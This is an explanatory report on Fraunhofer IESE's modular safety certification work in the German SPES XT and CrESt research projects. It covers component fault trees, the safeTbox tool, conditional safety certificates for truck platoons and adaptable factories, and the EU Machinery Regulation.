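# Fraunhofer IESE's work on modular safety certification in the SPES XT and CrESt projects

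## The two projects and Fraunhofer IESE's part in them

SPES XT (2012–2015) and CrESt (2017–2020) were German research projects in which companies, universities and research institutes developed methods for engineering embedded systems, the computers inside cars, aircraft and factory machines. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) funded both. The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE), an applied research institute in Kaiserslautern with a little over 200 employees, worked on safety in both projects. It studied how a manufacturer can show piece by piece that a system is safe, so that engineers don't have to start over when one part changes. This was harder in CrESt because the parts came from different manufacturers and were first connected during operation.

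### Embedded systems and safety cases

An embedded system is a computer built into a machine to control part of it, such as a car's brakes or airbags. Sensors measure something such as speed or temperature, software computes a response, and actuators carry it out. In *Model-Based Engineering of Embedded Systems*, Pohl, Hönninger and colleagues (2012) counted more than 70 such systems in a mid-range car.

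The maker of a system that can injure people has to test it and also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker usually starts from hazards, such as brakes failing to engage or engaging without a command, and traces each one to the faults that could cause it. The maker then sets out the design measures that make those faults rare or harmless enough, and the test results that show this. In safety certification, an assessor checks the argument against a standard and either accepts it or sends it back.

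The main safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which grades functions by risk on a scale of automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A, the lowest, to D. *Advanced Model-Based Engineering of Embedded Systems* (Pohl, Broy and colleagues, 2016), the book of the SPES XT project, uses a car's exterior lighting as a running example, in which the direction indicators are rated ASIL A and the low-beam headlights ASIL B.

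All of this happens at design time, while the system is being developed. Runtime, when the system operates, begins after the assessor has finished. This order works only if the developers know at design time what the system consists of and what will surround it, because a fault analysis covers only the components on its list and a test result holds only for the conditions of the test.

The modelling method of the SPES projects had the same built-in limit. In *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems*, the CrESt book, Böhm, Broy and colleagues (2021) describe the method's system model as static, meaning that nothing in the system's surroundings appears or disappears at runtime and the system's interface does not change. The model rests on what they call the closed world assumption, which holds that only events the developers considered will occur and that anything else counts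 as a failure.

For a lighting controller in one car model the assumption is reasonable, though maintaining it already takes a lot of work. A carmaker typically develops a new model from an old one, adding some functions and changing or dropping others, and then has to update the safety case to match. Pohl and colleagues therefore concluded that engineers need a modular safety assessment that they can update in parts.

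### Why a platoon breaks the assumption

A platoon is a group of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their speed by radio. The short gaps reduce air resistance and therefore fuel consumption, and they let more vehicles fit on the road. The lead vehicle keeps broadcasting an invitation to join, and a vehicle that accepts it joins at the rear and matches the speed of the others.

Böhm and colleagues call the controller in each vehicle a collaborative embedded system (CES), which is an embedded system that can join others while running to reach a goal it could not reach alone. They call the platoon a collaborative system group (CSG), the group that such systems form at runtime. They use two conditions from a 1998 paper by Maier to distinguish a CSG from an ordinary machine with many parts. Each member must be useful on its own, and the members must be developed and operated independently.

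Independent development causes the problem. Suppose an engineer at company A has to argue that A's truck will not run into the truck ahead. The safe gap depends on how hard the truck ahead can brake, how accurately it measures its own speed and how quickly its messages arrive. At 80 km/h a truck covers about 22 metres a second, so a braking message that comes 0.2 seconds late uses up more than four metres of the gap. The engineer can look up these three figures if A also built the truck ahead, but may not have access to them if company B built it.

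Testing every combination cannot solve the problem. Ten vehicle types can form 10,000 different platoons of four, since the order matters and a type can appear more than once. Nor can tests include a truck that company C will bring to market in three years, though it will respond to the same invitation to join a platoon. Böhm and colleagues distinguish two kinds of openness. A group may be open to more vehicles of known types, which makes the analysis bigger, or to new types, in which case the engineer at company A has no model of the new vehicle to analyse.

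The environment is also open. Vehicles in a platoon may perceive the same road differently, and the information they share may be imprecise, contradictory or missing. In such a setting, failure to recognise an object cannot be treated as a malfunction, so an object-recognition algorithm needs "unknown" as a possible output.

Developers still fix the type of group, its roles, and its interfaces and protocols before runtime. Böhm and colleagues also assume that the functions and physical architecture of each single CES are fully known at design time, leaving only the particular combination unknown. This suggests preparing as much of the safety argument as possible for each system in advance and settling the small remainder when the systems form a group. IESE's ConSerts (conditional safety certificates) follow this approach.

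CrESt's other main example was the adaptable factory, whose machines are rearranged for each product and must be approved as safe after each change. In the CrESt book's running example, production modules that can glue, solder or join parts combine to assemble many variants of quadrocopter, and the links between production lines change with demand. Engineers can stop a factory while they check it, but the vehicles in a platoon have to run the check themselves while driving on the motorway.

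### From SPES 2020 to CrESt

The research began with SPES 2020 (Software Platform Embedded Systems 2020). According to Fraunhofer IESE's press release *SPES 2020* (2009), the project had 23 million euros in funding over three years. Technische Universität München managed the consortium, which then consisted of five universities, three research institutes and 15 companies, including Siemens, Bosch and the aerospace group EADS. The project lasted until January 2012 and produced a common method for model-based development, in which engineers describe a system in formal models and derive the software and many of its checks from them. The project already addressed safety, and its book has a chapter on component fault trees, which divide failure analysis by component.

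SPES XT took over the method and applied it to problems that the industrial partners considered urgent. It ran from 1 May 2012 to 30 April 2015 with 21 partners, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *SPES_XT* page (FOKUS is a sister institute of IESE). Airbus, Daimler, Liebherr Aerospace and an electronics subsidiary of Audi sat alongside suppliers, toolmakers and universities. The work was organised into six "engineering challenges":

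- integrating software engineering with systems engineering
- making systems function properly in their physical surroundings
- distributing software over hardware in the best way
- validating designs as early as possible
- managing variants and reuse
- system qualities such as safety and real-time behaviour

Broy (2020) listed "modular safety and certification" first among the SPES XT topics on a slide in *From SPES to CrESt*, his retrospective on the series at CrESt's closing event.

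The total cost of SPES XT is unclear. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *SPES XT-Core* page lists a "total funded amount" of about 1.3 million euros and dates of May 2012 to July 2015. Despite the word "Core", the page describes the whole project, including all six challenges and 20 of the partners. But the sum cannot be the whole budget, because it would give each of those partners only 65,000 euros for three years of research. It was most likely the university's own share. In CrESt, the university received 800,000 euros out of about 15 million, according to its software institute paluno. The same sum and dates also appear on the university's *SPES 2020* page, although that project ended before May 2012. The July end date, which is three months later than the one FOKUS gives, therefore deserves little weight.

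Pohl and colleagues list topics that SPES XT left out, including open context, collaboration of embedded systems in dynamic networks, uncertainty at runtime, and runtime validation and verification. The list reads much like a plan for CrESt. Before CrESt began, BMBF started funding SPEDiT, a transfer project of about 4.25 million euros that ran from January 2016 to March 2019. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *SPEDiT* page, the project aimed to produce teaching material and try the SPES methods in industrial pilots.

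CrESt (Collaborative Embedded Systems) started in early 2017 under the direction of TU München. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *CrESt* page gives a budget of about 23 million euros, about 15 million of it from BMBF, and a total of 23 partners, 11 industrial and 12 academic. The appendix of the CrESt book also has 23 entries, but the book's preface gives the number as 22. FOKUS gives the end date as 31 January 2020, while TU München's *CrESt* page gives October 2020, the month of the closing event.

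The project again had engineering challenges, this time including architectures, dynamic context and context uncertainty. Its structure had two other dimensions: topics that cut across all the challenges, and case studies from industry. Besides platoons and factories, the case studies covered distributed power generation and fleets of transport robots.

SPES XT's partners included Daimler and an Audi subsidiary, but CrESt had no carmaker as a partner in its own name. Its automotive expertise came from the supplier Bosch, engineering service companies such as FEV and Bertrandt, and an institute at TU Berlin that Daimler had co-founded. This matters for the platoon because carmakers, whose vehicles would one day have to negotiate safety with competitors' vehicles, were mostly absent from the project that worked out how to do it.

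### What IESE did, and with whom

In SPES XT, IESE was the scientific lead for safety, one of the project's six engineering challenges. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *SPES_XT* page, the work was needed because development methods had changed several times over the decades, most recently with the arrival of models, while safety engineers were still using techniques almost 50 years old and could no longer keep pace with their own companies. The aim was a modular safety case, which covers one component or system and has an interface for combining it with others. IESE wanted engineers to build such cases inside the modelling tools they already used. The Open Safety Model, a shared format for linking safety analyses from different tools, was central to the results.

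IESE had the scientific lead but shared authorship of the SPES XT book's chapter on modular safety assurance with other institutions. The chapter's eleven authors include Santiago Velasco Moncada of IESE, Peter Battram of the Oldenburg institute OFFIS and Bastian Tenbergen of Duisburg-Essen. IESE also worked outside the safety challenge. Its researcher Thomas Kuhn co-wrote the chapter on distributing software over hardware, according to the publication list on OFFIS's page *SPES_XT Software Platform Embedded Systems 2020_XT*.

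Fraunhofer IESE lists context modelling, simulation and functional safety as its subjects in CrESt. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system's functions working correctly, or failing in a harmless way. IESE argued that some of the assessment had to move to runtime, because nobody could model, simulate and analyse every possible group of systems and context during development. Systems in operation would have to assess their situation, estimate how uncertain their information was, and validate the group they were about to join.

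The CrESt chapter on dynamic safety certification has nine authors. The first two are Velasco Moncada and Daniel Schneider, also of IESE, and the others include Ana Petrovska of TU München and Marc Zeller of Siemens. Emilia Cioroaica of IESE worked on uncertainty and co-wrote a 2019 scheme for classifying uncertainty in the information that members of a group exchange at runtime.

IESE's part in the projects is hardest to separate from that of the Technical University of Kaiserslautern. The two are separate institutions, and each was a partner in all three projects, but they are in the same town and share some senior staff. At the start of SPES 2020, Peter Liggesmeyer was both a professor of computer science at the university and one of the directors of IESE. Fraunhofer IESE announced a single sum of 1.5 million euros for both institutions, with three new posts planned at each. The university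 groups were to supply methods for safety analysis, and IESE was to contribute its experience of industrial practice.

The entries for Fraunhofer IESE and the university's chair for software dependability in the CrESt book still overlap years later. According to its entry, IESE contributed to modular, model-based safety cases and to combining different kinds of safety analysis in the earlier projects. The chair's entry describes its main contribution to CrESt as a new concept for developing dependable collaborative systems in open and uncertain surroundings. For a joint publication, the authors' names therefore indicate who did what better than the name of the town does.

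## Modular safety models built at design time in SPES XT

When SPES XT began, engineers could reuse a brake controller's design model from one car project in the next, but they usually had to redo the safety analysis by hand. The analysis covered the whole system and had no separate part for the controller. Trapp (2015), in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, reports that recertifying a modified avionics system can take more effort than certifying the original. Trapp also puts verification and certification at about 70% of total development cost.

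The work is a habilitation thesis that collects several years of research in Kaiserslautern. It attributes part of the problem to the systems themselves, because some architectures are so tangled that no safety method can compensate. But even a clean architecture didn't help much, because the safety documents were structured differently from the design and had no formal link to it. A developer could make a small change without noticing that it invalidated an analysis, and the safety engineers might never hear of it.

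### Fault trees and FMEA, one component at a time

A fault tree starts from an undesired event, such as an airbag firing on its own, and works backwards to the faults that could cause it. AND gates join faults that must occur together, and OR gates join faults that can each cause the event alone. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, starting from the ways each part can fail and listing the causes, effects and countermeasures for each, usually in a table.

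Neither FMEA nor fault tree analysis divides well along component boundaries. If component A sends a signal to component B, a conventional FMEA lists the failure in B as an effect in A's table and the failure in A as a cause in B's table, so engineers cannot complete either table without the other. In a fault tree, a single component's faults may appear on several branches, and an engineer who replaces the component has to find them all.

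Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel (2004) proposed a solution, the component fault tree (CFT), in *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees*, eight years before SPES XT started. Each component has its own small fault tree with inputs and outputs. Input failure modes are failures that reach the component from outside, such as a loss of power, and output failure modes are failures that show at its output, such as a missing signal. Gates link the input failure modes and the component's internal faults, called basic events, to the output failure modes. Engineers can write the trees separately, keep them in a library, and join them by connecting outputs to inputs, as they connect the components in the design.

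### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The layout is close to that of a controller with two processors and one power supply, an example that *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains* (Zeller and Montrone, 2021) takes from earlier work.

A machine has two identical distance sensors that share a power supply. Each sensor develops an internal fault with probability 0.001 per mission, and the supply fails with probability 0.00001. The engineer writes one tree for the sensor type, in which the output failure "no signal" occurs if the sensor has an internal fault or if the input failure "no power" arrives. The model uses this tree twice. The supply has its own tree, with "no power" as the output. The top event, no distance reading at all, occurs when both sensors give no signal. If S1 and S2 stand for the internal faults and P for the supply failure,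 the combined tree reduces to:

(S1 or P) and (S2 or P) = P or (S1 and S2)

The supply failure alone is enough to cause the top event, and so are the two sensor faults together. Safety engineers call these smallest sufficient combinations minimal cut sets. If the three faults are independent, the probability of the top event is about 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000011.

The manufacturer then switches to a better sensor with a fault probability of 0.0001. The engineer replaces only the sensor's tree and recalculates. The result is 0.00001001, still about 0.00001. A sensor ten times as reliable lowers the risk by only 9%, because the shared supply already accounted for ten elevenths of it. The supply now accounts for almost all of the risk, so the next improvement should be to the supply.

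In this example, if an analyst modelled the shared supply failure as two independent events, one for each original sensor, the result would be 0.00101 × 0.00101, or about 0.000001, which is more than ten times too low. A CFT avoids this error by keeping the supply failure as one event with a path to each sensor.

CFTs use the same mathematics as ordinary fault trees. *ALFRED* (2021) explains that removing the input and output failure modes turns a CFT back into a classic fault tree. Because the results serve as evidence in a safety case, someone has to show that the software calculates them correctly. Trapp's solution is to export the trees to established tools for which this has already been shown.

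Joining trees only works if the supplier and customer mean the same thing by a failure. Trapp gives the example of a wheel speed signal that is too high. The sensor may be faulty, the software may have the wrong wheel diameter, or the wheel may be spinning on ice while the sensor works correctly. A sensor self-test catches only the sensor fault. If the supplier's analyst assumes a wrong diameter and the customer's analyst assumes a sensor fault, their trees will fit together but the result will be wrong. Trapp therefore wants engineers to agree on a specific list of failure types for each system before they connect the trees.

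### From hazard to safety case

Trapp illustrates the sequence of steps with examples from an electric drivetrain. Engineers first identify the hazards of the whole vehicle, such as unwanted acceleration, and assess their risk.

They then attach failure logic to each component. The torque controller has a modular FMEA, which may cover only the component's own inputs, internals and outputs. If the algorithm is implemented wrongly or an input is too high, the controller computes the torque incorrectly, and the local effect is a control signal that is too high. Unwanted acceleration appears in the FMEA only as an informal note, since it depends on the rest of the vehicle. Another component, which computes the motor current from a control signal, has a CFT. Its output current is too high only if a supply signal arrives when it shouldn't and the current calculation is also wrong, because of either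 an internal error or a control signal that is too high.

A tool can combine the two models by translating the FMEA into a fault tree. It joins causes and failure modes with OR gates, and countermeasures with AND gates, because a failure gets through only if the countermeasure fails too. Trapp describes the translation as a simple worst-case estimate.

The safety concept specifies the requirements that keep these failures from causing harm. For the torque controller, a plausibility check catches any erroneous computation, whereas a check on how fast an input changes covers only one of the causes. Each component's part of the concept has an interface of guarantees, which state what the component ensures, and demands, which state what it needs from others. An AND/OR tree records which demands must be met for a guarantee to hold. Trapp treats the safety concept and the safety case as one document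 at different stages. As engineers attach analysis results and test reports to the requirements, the concept becomes a modular safety case.

Existing standards only partly support modular certification. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", meaning without a particular vehicle in mind, but according to Trapp it offers no method for checking afterwards that the supplier's guarantees match the carmaker's demands. In aviation, DO-297 lets an authority accept modules one by one, but only a complete system in a specific aircraft can be certified. A modular safety case can therefore shorten certification, but an assessor still has to certify the whole system.

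### The Open Safety Model and the partners' work

According to Fraunhofer IESE, engineers can use the Open Safety Model to combine FMEAs and fault trees into one system analysis and link it to a safety concept and a requirements database, even if some of the tools are not model-based. The Open Safety Model also automates consistency checks and part of the generation of safety models. For example, if a designer adds an input to a component, a tool can flag that the component's fault tree doesn't cover the new input.

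*Towards proper tool support for component-oriented and model-based development* (Velasco, 2016), an IESE report, describes an "Open Safety Analysis Model" that appears to be the same thing or its core. It also includes Markov chains, which represent a system as states and the rates of moving between them. Engineers need them where the order of events matters, since an ordinary fault tree does not represent time.

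IESE's partners worked on how to identify the failure modes. *Contract-Based Design of Embedded Systems Integrating Nominal Behavior and Safety* (2015), by Kaiser, Weber and colleagues at the engineering company Berner & Mattner, OFFIS and the University of Oldenburg, starts from contracts that describe normal behaviour. In one example, a system receives a signal every 50 milliseconds and guarantees a response within 10 to 14. Its first part takes 5 to 8 milliseconds and its second 5 to 6, so the guarantee follows from the parts. The paper then treats each way of breaking a contract as a failure mode and adds it to a CFT. The safety engineer doesn't have to identify the failure modes separately, but the list can only be as complete as the contracts. Buono, Ramich and colleagues, also at Berner & Mattner, built a tool that derives the hierarchy of a CFT from an existing model in Simulink,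 a common tool for designing control software.

The SPES XT book brings the work together in the chapter *Modular Safety Assurance*, by Boyer, Tenbergen and colleagues. The chapter adds a safety framework to the project's common modelling method, so engineers can trace safety models to the matching parts of the design. It cites aviation guidelines as well as ISO 26262, which fits its mix of authors. Six of the eleven are listed under companies: Arnaud Boyer of Airbus DS Electronic and Border Security, Michael Käßmeyer of Audi Electronics Venture, three people from Berner & Mattner, and Battram, who is listed under BOOM Software rather than OFFIS. Three more were at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, and only one was at IESE.

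In Pohl and colleagues' table of contents for the book, this chapter has no section on applying the methods to a case, although the previous chapter, on distributing software over hardware, has one. A separate eight-page chapter evaluates the whole modelling framework.

### safeTbox and its industrial use

IESE's tool for this work is safeTbox, an extension of the commercial modelling program Enterprise Architect. It covers hazard analysis, CFTs, safety concepts and safety cases. Fraunhofer IESE's *The History of safeTbox and the safeTbox Team* traces it to a fault tree program called UWG and a successor developed with Siemens. In 2013, during SPES XT, IESE started a version for Enterprise Architect called I-SafE, which became the technical basis of safeTbox. Velasco's report presents the Open Safety Analysis Model as the core of I-SafE, which links the tool closely to SPES XT, but IESE credits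 "a large number of projects" with the tool's growth. Fraunhofer IESE's *safeTbox* page names CrESt among the selected projects.

Hitachi is the best-documented industrial user. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels* describes how researchers from both organisations studied what safety engineering for automated vehicles must cover beyond ISO 26262, and developed an initial method with safeTbox support. They presented the results at the SafeComp conference in 2018. Shiro Yamaoka, a department manager in Hitachi's research and development group, reports "substantial success" and says that Hitachi designed a functional architecture for autonomous driving and analysed its safety at the same time. This was a research cooperation, and IESE's account doesn't mention a resulting product.

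On its *Automotive & Mobility* page, Fraunhofer IESE also lists its support for the safety concept of the e.GO Life, a small electric car, but doesn't say whether the engineers used safeTbox. The page has no figures to support IESE's promise that automated analyses will save customers time and money.

Outside IESE, engineers at Siemens and Bosch have used CFTs on real systems, and the commercial safety tool medini analyze now includes them. Its maker, Ansys, still keeps the feature behind a beta flag and warns that the cut set calculation is not yet fully qualified.

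### Do component fault trees save effort?

None of these accounts of the SPES XT methods reports a measured saving in hours or money. The closest to a test is *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, in which 18 participants from industry and academia solved avionics modelling tasks with both kinds of tree. The numbers of correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly between the two, although the participants rated the component version better. With 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

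Siemens and Bosch engineers reported more favourable experience from two anonymised industrial systems in *Model-based Reliability and Safety* (Höfig, Joanni and colleagues, 2021). They found changes easier to place because a change to one component usually stayed in that component's tree. Teams could also question each other across the interfaces. If one team learned that a bad input would cause a dangerous output, it could ask the team upstream what might produce that input. But the classic tree that the software generated for approval was hard to follow, even though it was logically identical to the hand-drawn one. This is a drawback for certification because an assessor has to read the tree. Höfig and colleagues offer these as observations and leave empirical measurement to future work.

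Large CFTs can be hard to read too. In one real vehicle system, IESE found that five hazards were enough to make the diagram too dense for engineers to tell which parts belonged to which hazard. In *Interactive information zoom on Component Fault Trees*, Velasco Moncada, Reich and Tchangou (2018) extended safeTbox with a new way to display the contents of nested trees. In 2020, as part of the CrESt work, IESE gave each hazard its own view of the same model.

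The demonstration used direction indicators. In one hazard, the driver signals left and the dashboard confirms left, but the right-hand lamp flashes, so the driver cannot notice the error. In another, the lamp stays dark while the dashboard shows it working. The views for the two hazards share many functions but few failure modes, and each is much easier to read than the merged diagram. Separate views also mean more diagrams to maintain, though safeTbox reduces some of this work by copying views and keeping their interfaces consistent. IESE tried the method while developing several vehicle subsystems, including brakes and battery management, but published only simplified examples and no measurements of review time or errors.

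### Failures that no single component explains

The main objection to working component by component is that some failures come from a cause that several components share, or from the way they interact. Höfig and colleagues warn against duplicating a tree for a redundant component without looking for common causes, and call thoughtless reuse in a new setting very risky. As the worked example showed, a CFT can handle a shared supply correctly, but only if the model includes it. Similarly, if two sensors overheat because they sit next to the same engine, their failures will appear independent until an analyst adds the engine's heat to the model.

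Trapp's answer is to include heat, radiation and power consumption in the interfaces as well as signals, and to forbid hidden side effects, for instance through shared memory. For the same purpose, Fraunhofer IESE introduced an analysis of common cause failures in version 3.0 of safeTbox. Version 3.3 includes systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions even when every component works as specified. A related weakness is that the paths along which failures spread in a CFT rest on the analyst's judgement. In *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*, Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021) check those paths by simulating the effects of errors.

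These additions make engineers more likely to find such failures, but they also make the approach less modular, because someone again has to look at the whole system. Trapp concedes that safety is "not a completely modular property" and that safe components can form an unsafe system even when all their stated demands are met. At design time, a safety expert can still check the complete system for such problems before it goes into operation.

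## Safety contracts checked at runtime in CrESt

When trucks form a platoon on the motorway, no safety expert can examine the complete system beforehand. CrESt therefore split the assessment into one stage at design time and another at runtime. Moncada, Schneider and colleagues (2020) describe both stages in *Dynamic safety certification for collaborative embedded systems at runtime*, chapter 8 of the CrESt book.

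At design time, the manufacturer gives each system a modular safety case that treats it as a stand-alone product. As in SPES XT, engineers analyse the system's hazards and possible faults and record its demands and guarantees.

When a group of systems forms at runtime, their safety cases are combined and the result is judged for the group as a whole. This requires information about which system depends on which. The person who arranges the machines can provide it in a factory, and the onboard computers can provide it in a platoon. Monitoring continues after the group has formed. If the conditions for safe cooperation no longer hold, the systems reduce their performance or stop cooperating.

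Möhrle (2020), who presented the work at CrESt's closing event, distinguishes two versions of the second stage. Vehicles in a platoon negotiate contracts with each other without human involvement. In the adaptable factory, software prepares the documents and a safety engineer approves them.

### The group specification

Two trucks can only negotiate in terms that their manufacturers already share. Moncada and colleagues therefore propose to specify and certify a platoon as an abstract system before any actual platoon exists. The specification then serves as a standard that manufacturers have to comply with if they want their trucks to join a platoon. Its designers work through three levels alongside safety engineers.

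At the business level, the designers define the platoon's purpose, its roles, the combinations of vehicles it allows and the services its members provide for each other. The safety engineers analyse hazards for the whole platoon and then for each role. They need both analyses because a platoon that fails to slow down can cause a mass collision, which is more severe than a single-vehicle crash.

At the functional level, the designers assign functions to roles and decide where members may differ. The safety engineers trace possible failures with component fault trees and choose countermeasures.

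At the contract level, the requirements become contracts precise enough for each manufacturer to verify. Functional contracts describe how a leader or follower behaves in each normal state, and safety contracts describe how it reacts to failures. Manufacturers use both only during development. Service contracts define the messages between leader and follower. ConSerts, which the vehicles exchange while driving, add guarantees about the safety-relevant data in those messages.

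### How a ConSert works

ConSerts predate CrESt, which began in 2017. IESE researchers introduced them in the 2010 workshop paper *Conditional safety certificates in open systems*. *Engineering conditional safety certificates for open adaptive systems* (2013) reports an industry feasibility study in agriculture, and Daniel Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems*, followed in 2014. CrESt added the group specification around ConSerts and rules for what a vehicle does when a contract fails.

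Schneider and Trapp, in *B-space* (2018), define a ConSert as a set of Boolean functions, one for each guarantee:

G = f(D1, …, Dm, R1, …, Rn)

Each D is a demand, which is true if a guarantee from another system satisfies it. Each R is runtime evidence, the yes-or-no result of a check during operation, such as whether a sensor works or radio messages arrive quickly enough. The function f combines these inputs using only AND and OR. The guarantee G holds if the result is true.

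Because f contains no NOT, an input that changes from true to false can remove a guarantee but never create one. The example code in Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* (2022), the introduction to an online handbook on ConSerts, treats an unknown sensor reading as false, so a sensor that stops reporting can only make the system more cautious.

Evaluation starts with the systems that place no demands on others and moves up to the application, in this case platooning. If several guarantees hold, the system selects the one that engineers ranked highest beforehand. These steps need little computing power because safety experts or an independent body check the underlying argument by hand before issuing the ConSert.

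### Two trucks and a failing sensor

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies safety contracts checked at runtime to a leader truck with a human driver and a follower that controls its own speed. The example comes from DEIS, a European project that overlapped with CrESt, but it uses the same kind of contract.

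The leader sends its speed to the follower. It measures the speed with wheel sensors and also calculates it from the engine speed. If both sources work, the leader guarantees that the reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high. If only the engine-based calculation works, it guarantees 4 km/h. The follower has two matching guarantee levels:

- **High quality:** the leader's error is at most 2 km/h, the radio delay is below 300 milliseconds, and the follower's own speed measurement works.
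- **Medium quality:** the leader's error is at most 4 km/h, and the other two conditions are the same.

Reich and colleagues don't give gaps in metres for the two levels, but their safe-distance formula makes it possible to work out an illustration. The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. If the follower keeps a constant speed until it brakes, the formula reduces to:

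gap = v_F × t + v_F² / (2 × b_F) − v_L² / (2 × b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and leader, b_F and b_L are their braking decelerations, and t is the follower's reaction time. Suppose the follower drives at 80 km/h, the leader reports 80 km/h, both trucks brake at 6 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, including the radio delay. If the reported speed can be wrong by up to 2 km/h, the leader may be driving at only 78 km/h and would stop sooner than its reported speed implies. The formula then gives 13.1 metres, which is rounded up to a permitted gap of 14 metres. With an error of up to 4 km/h, it gives 15.1 metres, which is rounded up to 16 metres.

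| State of the leader's speed sources | Leader's guarantee | Follower's guarantee | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | Within 2 km/h | High quality | 14 m |
| Wheel sensors fail | Within 4 km/h | Medium quality | 16 m |
| Both fail | None | None | No platooning |

When the wheel sensors fail, the follower drops back two metres and the platoon continues. Without the second guarantee level, the platoon would have to break up. The follower needs a moment to open the gap, and a real design would have to cover that interval too.

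The braking figures affect the gap much more than the speed error does. Reich and colleagues mention 9.81 m/s² as a possible worst-case assumption for the leader's braking. Using that figure instead of 6 m/s² increases the smaller gap from about 13 metres to about 28. In this example, a reliable guarantee about the leader's brakes would shorten the gap far more than a better speed signal would.

### When a contract fails

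The CrESt platoon reacts differently to two kinds of contract failure. A contract violation occurs when a vehicle can establish by itself that another is breaking its guarantee. For example, the follower's radar might show the leader driving at 70 km/h while the leader reports 80 and guarantees an error of at most 4. The follower then temporarily switches to a degraded mode as a precaution and notifies the leader.

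A contract discrepancy occurs when no available guarantee satisfies a demand, as in the last row of the table. The follower then no longer has a basis for driving so close to the vehicle ahead, even though no vehicle has broken a contract. The follower ends the collaboration with that vehicle, and the platoon splits into smaller ones.

The CrESt partners tested part of the platoon design in Simulink. Moncada and colleagues describe the simulation, in which three vehicles already driving as a platoon travel on a straight motorway without inclines or tunnels. They evaluated one safety contract and injected a fault into a distance sensor. A separate function was meant to catch invalid sensor values before they reached the controller. They call the scenario "highly simplified" and give limited effort as the reason.

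The curves in the chapter come from a run without error detection and degradation. In that run, the faulty sensor disturbs the distances between the vehicles, but the third vehicle still follows the one ahead because it receives correct speed data. This confirms that the fault needs handling, but it doesn't measure how well the contract handles it. The simulation started with the platoon already formed, so it didn't cover a vehicle joining.

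### The factory version

Researchers from Bosch, Siemens and the Technical University of Kaiserslautern helped write the chapter and developed much of the factory version. Their case study is a small assembly cell in which a robot arm and other equipment build a pulley wheel from a roll, an axle and two discs.

Each machine comes with information about its possible failures. The product's designers specify how serious each failure would be for the product, and software combines the two sets of information whenever the equipment or the product changes. For product quality, the software calculates a risk priority number by multiplying ratings for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect.

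The highest number in the first plan was 100, for damage to the parts while the robot mounts the roll on the second disc (severity 5, occurrence 4, detection 5). A second plan used a more reliable robot arm and replaced a worker's visual inspection with a laser scanner, which lowered the occurrence and detection ratings to 2 each and the number to 20. The figures are illustrative and describe the risk of a defective product, not of injury. Because the ratings are only rough rankings, the result doesn't mean that the risk became five times smaller.

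The software assesses injuries separately, using performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). If a worker loads parts by hand, the moving robot could cause a severe shearing injury, which requires protection at level e. The robot's safety cover reaches that level, so the software can match the cover to the hazard.

The AutoSafety tool then assembles the machines' modular safety cases into one for the whole cell and shows which parts the current data support. Safety engineers can correct or complete the entries before they approve the cell. Moncada and colleagues expect this to speed up approval, but they don't report how much time it saved on the demonstrator.

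### What the new machinery law changes

The chapter bases the engineer's responsibility on the European Machinery Directive of 2006. According to Murphy's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (2026), the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 and is directly applicable law. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that the directive still applies to machinery that reaches the market before that date, and that companies will still be able to assess lower-risk machinery themselves.

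The rules on modifications matter most for an adaptable factory. According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, anyone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not foresee counts as the manufacturer if the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing one. They then have to carry out a full conformity assessment and attach a new CE mark, which declares compliance with EU rules.

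A factory that rearranges its machines for every product could hardly do this each time. It therefore has both a legal and a technical reason to use only arrangements that the manufacturers foresaw, and modular safety cases could help document which ones qualify. AutoSafety's division of labour still applies under the new rules, since software can prepare the assessment but a person or company must take responsibility for it.

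According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an EU amendment in force since July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for AI used in machine safety functions into the Machinery Regulation. The matching harmonised standards are not yet available. Until they are, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take the state of science into account, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

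### What the contracts depend on

A ConSert evaluation only shows that the guarantees follow from its inputs. If those inputs are wrong, the platoon can be unsafe even though the evaluation is logically correct.

Manufacturers first need a common standard. They have to mean the same thing by a term such as "speed error", just as when they join fault trees. They also have to agree on the level of confidence behind it and on a procedure for exchanging and evaluating the ConSerts. Schneider and Trapp suggest that getting an industry's companies to agree may be the most important challenge. CrESt had no carmaker among its partners, so it could hardly test this for platoons.

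Agriculture is a more favourable case because farm machines already share a communication standard that lets a baler control the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The farmer can also run the safety check while both machines stand still. But Schneider and Trapp reported in 2018 that the applications on the market worked only for specific pairs of machines that the manufacturers had analysed together.

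The certificates also have to be accurate and up to date. It helps if an independent body manually checks a ConSert when it is issued, but brakes wear out and software changes afterwards. Runtime evidence reveals such changes only if engineers included a check for them. The follower can detect a false speed message with its own radar, but it has no comparable way to verify the leader's braking ability before an emergency. Deliberate manipulation is another problem, and in 2016 the European project EMC2, which also worked with ConSerts, was still investigating support for security, according to its *WP6* slides.

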